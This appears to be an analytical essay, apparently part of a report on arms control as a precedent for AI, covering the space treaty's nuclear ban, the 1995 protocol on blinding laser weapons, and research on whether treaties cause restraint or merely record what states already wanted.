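The critics have the stronger case about the first few decades. A treaty deserves little credit for preventing weapons that both sides considered worse than the ones they had, and the Soviet Union built the one orbital system it found useful without violating the treaty's wording. The defenders' best evidence is more recent. Article IV bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit for any purpose, so it covers a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which hardly anyone had in mind in 1966. If governments had waited until such a weapon was attractive, Russia would probably have refused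 to ban it. To put one in orbit now, Russia would have to break a treaty it says it strictly observes, or give a year's notice and leave.

The ban may not be enough to stop Russia from putting a nuclear weapon in orbit. A denial is easy to make, and a government that badly wanted the weapon would also want to keep it secret. If Russia launches Sputnik-S, critics can say that the ban held only as long as nobody had a use for the weapon. If it does not, the reason could be the treaty, the risk to Russia's own satellites or China's anger, and outsiders may never learn which. Even so, the ban has some practical value. Other governments do not have to argue about whether a nuclear weapon in orbit is acceptable, and can go straight to whether it exists and what to do about it. They are still arguing about whether interceptors and jammers, which no rule covers, are acceptable.

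These benefits are modest, and people who propose the space treaty as a model for AI sometimes expect much more from it. An early, easy ban can also reduce the pressure for a harder one, because governments that sign it can claim to have dealt with the problem. Article V of the Seabed Treaty committed the parties to keep negotiating on further measures to prevent an arms race on the ocean floor, but more than fifty years later they have not agreed on any.

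## Why were blinding lasers banned before they were widely used?

Governments adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995, mainly out of concern for the people such weapons would blind. Fears about a nuclear arms race had led to the space and seabed treaties, but nobody expected a portable laser to upset the balance between the great powers.

Lasers are dangerous to eyes because the eye focuses light. In the dark, the pupil opens to about 7 mm, and the lens can focus a beam onto a spot on the retina about 0.02 mm wide. The light there is (7 / 0.02)² ≈ 120,000 times as intense as at the pupil, so a beam too weak to hurt the skin can burn the retina. Binoculars increase the danger because a 50 mm lens collects about 50 times as much light as the pupil would and sends it into the eye.

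### From science fiction to a sales leaflet

Armies had used lasers to measure distances and mark targets since around 1970. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, later led the campaign against lasers aimed at people, but governments made the first attempts at a rule. According to a legal memorandum in an ICRC casebook, a few countries raised the subject at the 1978–1980 conference that produced the CCW, but dropped it for lack of support. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to condemn the use of lasers against people. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction.

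The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Laser engineers and eye doctors studied what the weapons would do, and surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. The last meeting included 37 government officials from 22 countries. They disagreed about whether the law already forbade blinding soldiers with lasers, but the great majority wanted a specific rule.

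Public anger about landmines gave them a chance. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly to tighten its landmine rules, and Sweden pressed the other governments to leave room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries supported one on lasers. Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said, "We do not believe that such a protocol is advisable," because the harm to legitimate uses of lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The conference was likely to require consensus, so one country could have blocked the protocol.

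That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber," the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed the ability to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major application. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted on an M-16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programs. Doswald-Beck credits that publication, the press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC with prompting a high-level Pentagon review. In July, 51 members of Congress asked the defense secretary, William Perry, to support a ban.

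On 31 August the Pentagon approved a contract for 50 prototypes of the LCMS, the first step in a plan to buy about 2,500. But the next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them. In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that Perry's wording would let every existing American program continue. On 5 October, however, the army received orders to stop the LCMS. China, which had not made its position clear before the conference, also accepted the protocol, and delegates adopted it the following week.

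### Why blindness seemed worse than other wounds

The argument for the ban rested on an old rule in the laws of war against superfluous injury. In 1868 governments meeting in St Petersburg renounced small exploding bullets because an ordinary bullet already put a soldier out of action, and the explosion only made the wound worse. The Hague Regulations of 1907 and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions turned this reasoning into a general rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The rule allows terrible wounds if they serve a military purpose that a less cruel weapon could not. Lawyers therefore have to compare the harm a weapon normally does with what an army gains by using it.

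Supporters of the ban considered blindness one of the worst injuries a weapon could cause. According to Human Rights Watch, about half of the soldiers wounded in modern wars return to duty within fifty days, but a burned retina does not heal. Sight supplies 80 to 90 percent of the information that people get from their senses. Sudden blindness often leads to severe depression, and an invisible, silent beam could frighten whole units. Protective goggles that block one wavelength may let another through. Shell fragments also blind people, but soldiers aiming lasers at the eyes would do so deliberately and repeatedly.

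Human Rights Watch interviewed people working on the American laser programs and concluded that the weapons had little military use. In a tank battle, long-range guided weapons would do far more damage than the lasers. In small operations, the lasers' size, weight, cost and unreliability were drawbacks.

American military lawyers had applied the same rule and concluded that blinding was lawful. Opponents of regulation told the ICRC that blindness was no worse than other injuries likely on a battlefield. The rule provides no measure for comparing injuries that could settle such a dispute, and many officials resisted the idea of any limit on what an army could do to enemy soldiers in combat. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recounts that Sweden thought blinding was already illegal but wanted a treaty to end the argument.

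Self-interest also helped bring about the ban, because a military that didn't care about blinding enemy soldiers could still conclude that its own troops would be safer if nobody had the weapon. The ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Its experts estimated that rich countries would have these lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, after which their own troops would be targets. They also expected terrorists and repressive governments to get the weapons.

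### Is it better to be blind than dead?

The protocol left it legal to kill a soldier with a bullet, a bomb or even a laser. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* objects that an army may burn people to death with a laser but may not design one to blind them. The essay also criticizes the ICRC's claim that blinded people are "virtually unable to work or to function independently." An earlier Just Security post by the same author calls this view of disabled people insensitive and outdated. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, considers the ban a success but calls the distinction "morally bizarre."

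Human Rights Watch replied that armies did not want lasers as a humane alternative to killing. A soldier who has just lost his sight is easier to shoot, so lethal fire would probably follow. An army that bought blinding lasers would also keep its rifles, so it would still kill people and would blind others who might otherwise have escaped unharmed.

This answer works well for a battlefield but less well for a checkpoint, where guards might shoot a driver who fails to stop and blinding the driver could be the lesser harm. But temporarily dazzling the driver can serve the same purpose, and the protocol allows it. The critics are right about the ICRC's picture of blind people's lives, but the case for a ban does not depend on that picture, because an injury can be needlessly cruel even if many people live well afterward.

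### What the protocol prohibits

Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Like the chemical treaty's general-purpose criterion, it defines a weapon by its purpose, but here that means the purpose the weapon was designed for, regardless of how its owner intends to use it.

Delegates disagreed about what the word "specifically" meant. The Americans said the ban would cover a weapon with several functions if one of them was blinding. The French understood the word to mean "exclusively," and the British preferred "primarily." Under the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second use. According to Doswald-Beck, the ICRC urged the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, and they agreed. The ban now covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their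 combat functions."

The ban covers only the blinding of a naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. This limit came from the United States, which wanted lasers that disable enemy optical equipment to stay legal. Article 3 also exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment.

Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions, including training their troops, to avoid permanently blinding people with any laser. Most delegations had been willing to accept a flat ban on using any laser to blind people as a method of warfare. But Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. The German delegates replied that the concern should be for the victims. In the end, Article 2 placed the duty on governments rather than individual soldiers.

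Article 4 has an oddly narrow definition of permanent blindness. It requires a lasting, seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to less than 20/200 measured with both eyes. Read literally, this does not cover a soldier blinded in only one eye. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from something that most people can see at 200 feet. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale is better for measuring vision loss from cataracts, which blur everything, than from lasers, which destroy patches of the retina, but some delegations insisted on a number anyway.

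Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Austria did win a ban on transferring the weapons to anyone, so that a party could not supply a country outside the protocol.

The protocol has no inspectors and no procedure for investigating complaints. Austria's draft would have required parties to consult each other about problems, but the delegates ran out of time and dropped the requirement. The lack of inspection matters less for the ban on use, because victims survive and doctors can often recognize a laser burn on a retina. But an injury does not show what the weapon was designed to do, and an army could secretly stockpile blinding rifles.

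### A rifle, a rangefinder and a dazzler

The ban clearly covers the ZM-87. Norinco advertised it for injuring eyes as well as damaging sensors, so blinding was one of its combat functions, and no party may use or sell it. If Norinco had advertised the same device only for use against gunsights, the beam would have been just as dangerous, but the company could have pointed to Article 3. The US Army had defended the LCMS in this way.

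Doswald-Beck argues that this defense fails for simple optics such as binoculars, because the laser passes through without damaging them and burns the eye behind. The blindness is therefore deliberate rather than incidental. This is a sensible reading of Article 3, but Article 1 still protects only unenhanced vision. A government could claim that the ban does not cover a weapon designed solely to blind people looking through binoculars, though the rule against superfluous injury would still apply.

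A laser rangefinder measures distance by timing the reflection of a short pulse. Some can permanently blind a person who looks into the beam, but they are lawful because they are meant for measurement. Article 2 still requires armies to take precautions against blinding people. They can train soldiers not to point rangefinders at faces, or buy models with a wavelength that the front of the eye absorbs before it reaches the retina. Doswald-Beck reads the article as also forbidding commanders to order troops to blind the enemy with rangefinders.

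Dazzlers are harder to classify. They use bright light to overwhelm a person's vision for seconds or minutes, and the protocol does not restrict temporary blindness. But a laser that dazzles at one distance can do permanent damage closer in. Take a beam that, at 1,000 meters, has one-tenth of the intensity needed to injure the retina. Ignoring losses in the air and the beam's starting width, intensity rises with the inverse square of the distance, so the beam reaches the dangerous level at:

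1,000 / √10 ≈ 316 meters

At 100 meters it is ten times over the limit. Some dazzlers therefore measure the distance to the target and cut the power if a person is too close, while others rely on the operator's judgment. As the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that the growing number of dazzler programs could be "blinding laser weapons in disguise."

### Members and alleged breaches

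The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. China joined that November, Russia in 1999 and the United States in January 2009. The latest of its 111 parties, Trinidad and Tobago, joined in July 2024, according to the United Nations' official list, *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*. Iran, Egypt and both Koreas are among the countries that have not joined. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parent convention had 128 parties in November 2026, when its members again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

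Lasers had reached the battlefield before blinding lasers were banned in 1995. British warships carried dazzlers in the early 1980s, and American military intelligence considered it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the war between Iran and Iraq. The ICRC therefore overstated slightly when it celebrated the ban as the first to precede a weapon's deployment since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). The 1899 ban on gas shells, which failed in the First World War, also came before anyone had used them on a large scale.

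In the 1991 Gulf War, a flash from an Iraqi position instantly blinded an American soldier looking through a monocular rangefinder, according to the ICRC's account in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995). The protocol might not have covered the attack even if it had been in force, because the soldier was using an optical instrument and the Iraqi device may also have been a rangefinder.

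Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had ever violated the ban and no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. The second claim is too strong given the earlier reports, but no confirmed violation of the protocol has come to light since. Norinco made about 22 ZM-87s and stopped in 2000, according to Wikipedia's *ZM-87*. The article also mentions American allegations that Chinese, Russian and North Korean forces used such devices later. If the 2000 date is right, Norinco kept making ZM-87s for more than a year after China joined the protocol, which does not forbid production.

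Recent accusations mostly involve temporary effects. In February 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had aimed a military-grade laser at one of its vessels and briefly blinded some of the crew (Gomez 2023, *Philippines accuses China of using military-grade laser against coast guard vessel*). ABS-CBN's *China's laser use not armed attack but can be new escalation* reports that China said it had used a harmless handheld device and had not directed it at the crew. Friis lists cases of China dazzling American and Australian aircraft since at least 2018, from the Pacific to the Horn of Africa.

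Even if the Philippine account is accurate, causing temporary blindness does not violate the protocol. The incident also took place in peacetime, and the CCW applies to armed conflict. Germany, Ireland, Poland and several other parties have declared that they will respect the protocol in peacetime too, but China has not.

### Lasers against drones

Cheap drones have given armies a much better reason to buy lasers than they had in 1995. A missile that shoots down a drone can cost far more than the drone, while a laser shot uses little more than electricity. Ships and vehicles can now carry lasers that hit targets up to 20 km away, according to Urbain (2026). The Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* describes Israel's Iron Beam, which tracks incoming projectiles and heats them with two high-energy lasers, and says Russia, China and Iran reportedly have or are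 developing similar systems.

American forces used lasers against drones inside the United States in 2026. In February they mistakenly shot down a border agency's drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, according to *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). In August they shot down three drones belonging to Mexican drug cartels, in the Rio Grande Valley according to *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026). A week later the head of the US Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, ordered the Navy to get high-energy lasers to sailors faster. One of the Navy's systems, HELIOS, combines a high-energy laser with a dazzler, according to *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026). Keller (2026) is skeptical about the pace in *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet*. Several warships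 already carry a separate dazzler called ODIN, but existing ships lack the electrical power for stronger lasers on a large scale.

The protocol does not ban any of these weapons if they were designed to destroy drones or overwhelm their cameras. But a beam that burns through a drone's wing can blind a person far beyond the drone, and reflections can be dangerous too, so the duty of precaution matters more than it did when most military lasers only measured distances. The protocol may also bind only one side in a conflict. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) compares China, which is bound by the protocol, with Indonesia, which is not.

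### Why have armies complied?

Blinding lasers were banned before they were widely used in large part because they had little military value. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on tactical laser weapons by 1995, but it had not fully fielded any, even though no treaty prevented it from doing so. Human Rights Watch, which strongly supported the ban, thought the weapons were of little use.

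The army had a signed contract for the LCMS on 31 August and orders to cancel it on 5 October. In those five weeks the Pentagon's policy changed under pressure from Congress, campaigners and the approaching conference, but the weapon was no less useful. The deputy defense secretary, John White, decided that the program did not fit the new policy, and a Pentagon briefing presented the cancellation as a chance to stop a dangerous weapon from spreading. The cancellation is the best evidence that stigma mattered, because the final text arguably allowed the LCMS as a weapon against optical equipment, so the United States gave up more than it had to.

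Substitutes made the ban easier to accept. Armies kept their rangefinders, target markers and dazzlers, and as Crootof points out, a dazzler can often achieve what a blinding weapon would. Human Rights Watch argues that stigma may also have restrained countries outside the protocol. That is possible, but a country that saw no use for the weapon would have held back anyway.

Governments most likely gave up blinding lasers easily because the weapons had little value and good substitutes, and the campaign got them to do so before a few thousand lasers reached the troops. Anti-drone lasers could increase the temptation to blind people. An army with hundreds of them will already have the beams and tracking systems needed to do so at long range. It would not have to design a new weapon, so Article 1 might never apply, and restraint would depend on commanders' orders.

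## Did the treaties cause the restraint, or record what states already wanted?

An army that never wanted blinding lasers gives up nothing by obeying the ban on them, so its compliance is weak evidence that the ban changed its behavior. The same doubt applies to every treaty that states are free to join or refuse, because governments are more likely to accept rules they expect to find easy to follow. With this selection effect, members may behave better than non-members even if the treaty influences no one.

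Suppose 100 states can join a treaty against a weapon that 20 of them want. Only four of those 20 join, perhaps because an ally insisted, while 76 of the other 80 do. Half of the states that want the weapon try to build it, among members and non-members alike, and none of the others try.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| States that want the weapon | 4 | 16 |
| States that do not want it | 76 | 4 |
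| States that try to build it | 2 | 8 |
| Share that try | 2.5% | 40% |

Non-members are 16 times as likely as members to try to get the weapon, although the treaty changes nothing. The same ten states would have tried without it. A researcher who knew which 20 states wanted the weapon could compare only those, and would find that half the members and half the non-members among them tried to get it. But governments usually hide that they want a forbidden weapon.

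Selection can also hide a real effect. The United States pressed allies it suspected of wanting the bomb, such as South Korea, to join the NPT. If many such states join under pressure, the membership will include many that are tempted to build the bomb, and the treaty can look less effective than it is.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how different kinds of government end up in the same treaty. One has no interest in nuclear weapons and joins gladly, because it gets help with civilian technology and avoids criticism. Another was planning to build the bomb but joins under pressure from allies, and inspections and possible sanctions then stand in its way. In a third country, the leaders who signed lose power, and their successors want the bomb but cannot expel the inspectors without revealing their plans. The treaty makes no difference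 to the first government and a great deal to the other two, but all three appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons.

### Do states promise only what is easy?

In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes pointed out that states keep most of their treaty promises, even though other states rarely punish violations. When states failed to comply, the scholars mostly blamed vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change. They recommended technical help and discussion instead of penalties.

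In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is good but argue that this does not show the treaties changed what states did. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts about the same number of mistakes, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She does not notice that her orchestras have switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

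Downs and his co-authors therefore measure a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate the problem with two countries that each start with a 100 percent tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. The cheated country can retaliate by raising its own tariff for a while, and the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. Even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

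On this view, a high rate of compliance with shallow treaties is no reason to think deep ones can work without enforcement. The argument is convincing, but depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from what states were doing when they signed, or from the trend before then. By either measure, a pre-emptive ban looks shallow because nobody has the weapon yet, even if the ban prevents an arms race that would have started five years later.

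### Sorting states or changing them

A 2005 dispute about compliance with International Monetary Fund rules showed how much the answer can depend on statistical method. Members of the Fund can accept Article VIII of its charter, which commits them not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday transactions with foreigners. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions than those that had not.

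Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that governments that signed might differ from those that did not in ways that no dataset records, such as their determination to keep their markets open. Von Stein modeled the decision to sign and later behavior together to account for these hidden differences, and found that the commitment itself had little effect. It had mostly screened governments, separating those already willing to comply from the rest.

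Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. This makes sense, because a treaty can screen governments only if breaking it has consequences. Otherwise, governments with no intention of complying would sign too. Simmons and Hopkins also criticized von Stein's method for relying on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors were distributed. They instead used matching, which pairs cases with similar measured characteristics before comparing them, and found a substantial effect, close to the original estimate.

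Von Stein's method can correct for hidden differences between governments only if its assumptions about those differences are right. Matching needs fewer assumptions of that kind, but researchers cannot match governments on traits that nobody has measured.

The political scientist Yonatan Lupu later tried to measure these missing preferences. He inferred how willing each government was to make commitments from the other treaties it had joined, then compared similar governments. Ratifying the convention on discrimination against women appeared to improve women's political, economic and social rights. Ratifying the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights had no significant effect on torture or extrajudicial killing. Because the same method gave different results for different treaties, selection can't be assumed to explain all compliance or none of it.

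### Measuring the nuclear treaty's effect

Researchers have done more statistical work on the NPT than on any of the other four weapons treaties. By 2016, 13 quantitative studies had tested whether it was associated with less proliferation. Six found that it was, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

That year Matthew Fuhrmann and Lupu published a more careful attempt, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, which CSIS calls the most advanced so far. They treated each country in each year as one observation, and matched members with non-members that were alike in many respects, including the estimated probability of ratifying the treaty. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

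A gap of that size would mean little without the matching, since the invented treaty above produced a larger gap even though it had no effect. The matched comparison still has problems. Governments keep weapons programs secret, so researchers disagree about when some of them began and ended. So few countries have built the bomb that reclassifying one or two can change a result. The estimated probability of ratifying is also an imperfect guide to whether a government secretly wants nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested whether a hidden factor could reverse their finding and concluded that its effect would have to be quite large.

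The comparison is also weaker for recent decades, because almost every country has now joined. And it may understate the treaty's effect, because exporters that required safeguards under Article III made the bomb harder to build for countries outside the treaty too, which would narrow the gap between members and non-members.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* explains that optimists expect the treaty to work because it makes cheating riskier by giving governments information about one another's behavior. Optimists also point out that few members have left the treaty or built the bomb, but the record would be similar if the members had never wanted the bomb.

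A randomized trial would settle the question, but countries can't be randomly assigned to treaties. CSIS therefore suggests that the NPT's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question," an econometrics term for one that the available data cannot answer. The matched comparison should still make a skeptic somewhat more confident that the NPT reduced proliferation, though it doesn't show by how much.

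### What 224 evaluations found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest study of the subject, and its conclusion, stated in the title, is discouraging. The team spent ten years reviewing research into treaties of all kinds. According to Steven Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. They then pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

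Only trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended. Some of the others may even have done harm, according to York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022). Of the features negotiators can choose, enforcement had the clearest link to success. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise governments to use it more.

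The link between enforcement and success fits the argument about depth, but it has a selection problem of its own. Governments may write penalties into a treaty when they are already serious about its goal, and that seriousness could explain both the penalties and the results. The average also combines very different promises. A government that tortures prisoners does not give its neighbors a reason to torture theirs, so it risks little retaliation. If it raises tariffs or builds missiles, others can respond in kind. Arms treaties resemble trade treaties in this respect, which is a reason not to apply the discouraging average to them directly.

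Nor is inspection the same as enforcement, since the IAEA can report a breach but not punish it.

### Why rivals rarely agree to limits

Arms control is uncommon, so the treaties that exist are an unusual sample. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could often keep the same military balance for less money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, so it is puzzling that they seldom do.

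Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for inspection makes agreements hard to reach. An agreement has to be transparent enough that cheating would probably be detected. But inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn where a country is weak, and its rival could use that knowledge in a war. The two sides cannot reach a deal if any inspection thorough enough to satisfy one would expose too much about the other.

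Their model makes the need for transparency precise. Take a country that has promised not to build a new weapon. Let *p* be the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and *d* the chance that monitors catch a program that has not yet succeeded. *R* is what the country would lose if the agreement collapsed, *G* is what it would gain from having the weapon, and *c* is the cost of the program. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the country has no reason to cheat if:

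(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*) × *R* ≥ *p* × *G* − *c*

The left side is the expected loss, since the agreement ends if the program succeeds and becomes public or if the monitors catch it first. The right side is the expected gain. Suppose *p* is 0.1, *R* is 10, *G* is 50 and *c* is 1. The expected gain is then 4, and monitors must have at least a 33 percent chance of catching a program in each period. If a program could succeed twice as fast, with *p* at 0.2 and all else equal, they would need an 88 percent chance. Spies and satellites might achieve the lower figure, but the higher one would probably require on-site inspections, at which point monitoring starts to endanger security.

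The naval treaties between the world wars fit this pattern. The great powers limited battleships in 1922 and 1930 because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could count the hulls. They could not agree to limit aircraft because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have told the difference, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material were so low that the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard," and the government feared that France would stop trusting British promises of protection if it learned of the shortage.

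In Iraq during the 1990s, the places inspectors most needed to search included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him and reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. He obstructed the visits, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, but by then the weapons no longer existed.

American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify compliance without exposing military secrets in the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them at its own sites, and the final treaty was narrower. The solution included a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted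 ones.

These three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the obstacle is important. But the theory does not show that states behave differently because of the agreements they reach. Coe and Vaynman assume that the country would build the weapon without a deal. They set aside as uninteresting the case in which it would not, which is the shallow treaty that Downs and colleagues had in mind. The Outer Space and Seabed treaties, which rivals could mostly monitor for themselves, might fit either case.

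Their theory does help explain the value of the two standing inspectorates. An independent body can look inside a state's plant and tell other governments only whether that state is complying. This works as long as the state believes that the inspectors are impartial and include no rival's spies.

Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes its rivals less sure of what it will do. A new leader may then bring about both the treaty and the restraint that follows it, so in such cases a change in behavior right after a treaty is poor evidence that the treaty caused it. Gorbachev's government accepted chemical inspections while it was also trying to reduce military competition in general, and South Africa gave up its bombs as apartheid was ending.

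### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) surveys attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient prohibitions on poison to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and explains their success or failure with two tests.

Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible it seems because it is cruel, kills indiscriminately or upsets the political order. Military value matters most. States have come much closer to abolishing gas than nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are far more destructive, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to those who have them.

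Feasibility is whether states could keep an agreement they wanted. It is higher when the line is clear, armed forces can obey the rule, each side can see what the others are doing, and few countries need to agree. Complete bans have generally lasted better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some situations. For example, maritime law required a submarine to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In 1940 Germany and Britain both avoided attacking each other's cities until German aircraft bombed central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, and the restraint collapsed.

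The survey rates the seabed and laser treaties as successful, and the nuclear and chemical treaties as generally successful with some exceptions. It also counts the space treaty as a success. But it defines success as restrained behavior, whatever the reason for it, so the treaties that required the least of their members get some of the best ratings. By the survey's own account, many successes involve weapons that were not particularly effective.

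In the cases Scharre and Lamberth examined in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, it made little or no difference whether an agreement was legally binding. States used gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while the United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from deploying neutron bombs even though no treaty banned them. States usually show restraint because they fear that an enemy will reply in kind. Scharre and Lamberth cite James Morrow, who concluded from a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 that "unilateral restraint is rare." In those wars, a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

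Treaties still matter when restraint depends on reciprocity, because both sides must know what the limit is. Morrow found that treaties often helped states coordinate on one. Many NPT members, for example, will forgo a weapon only if their rivals do. For such governments, a treaty therefore both records what they already wanted and causes the restraint.

Treaties reflect some states' wishes more than others'. The scholar Hedley Bull thought that the NPT and other Cold War agreements served the superpowers' joint interest in "the existing distribution of power," according to an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. The NPT could record what the United States and the Soviet Union wanted while constraining a government like South Korea's.

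### The decline of verified agreements

If a treaty needs inspections and penalties to have an effect of its own, recent history is not encouraging. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, April 2026) uses a database at Uppsala University in Sweden to sort 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by their level of oversight. In the strongest group, an independent body can check what states report. In the next, states report on themselves and nobody checks, followed by a group that only provides for consultation. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, has no oversight at all.

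Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 with no successor. Its inspections had stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. Russian President Vladimir Putin had proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. President Trump did not take up the offer and said he would seek a broader agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*.

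Wan and colleagues argue that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. That is plausible, but they describe patterns in their data without testing what caused them. Counting new agreements also exaggerates the decline. The OPCW, for example, carried out thousands of inspections in the 2000s under a treaty from the 1990s, without needing a new one. The figures also don't show whether agreements without oversight fail more often, and the laser protocol, which has no oversight, has had no confirmed violations.

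In *Signed but Not Sealed*, another team, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, used the same database to study states that sign agreements but do not ratify them. They found no significant relationship between the gap in signatures and ratifications and the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. They suspect that domestic politics matters more than an agreement's design. The result is some evidence against the fear that strict inspections drive members away, though negotiators may include strict inspections only where they expect governments to accept them.

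How states behave after a treaty ends can be better evidence of its effect than how they behaved while it was in force. On 2 August 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty, accusing Russia of violating it. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a range the treaty had banned. The treaty had evidently blocked a weapon that the American military wanted. New START will provide a similar test. If the American and Russian arsenals stay near the old limits for years, the limits probably reflected what both governments wanted. Rapid growth would suggest that the treaty had been restraining them, although each side would also be reacting to the other and to China's buildup.

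### How the five treaties compare

The evidence that a treaty itself caused restraint is strongest for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is the only one of the five for which researchers have seriously tried to correct statistically for the possibility that states joined because they already wanted restraint. Many governments have also badly wanted the weapon it bans, so indifference cannot explain all of the restraint. Researchers can trace some effects directly to the treaty, such as the export controls that suppliers built on Article III. The main rival explanation is American protection and pressure, which often reached the same countries at the same time as the treaty.

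Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so too few remain outside it for a comparison like Fuhrmann and Lupu's. The best evidence of its effect is that governments opened thousands of private factories to foreign inspectors, which they would hardly have done without it. Its effect on the stockpiles is less certain, since the superpowers had already agreed in 1990 to cut theirs to 5,000 tonnes each. The convention deserves more credit for eliminating the last few thousand tonnes than for eliminating all 72,304 tonnes.

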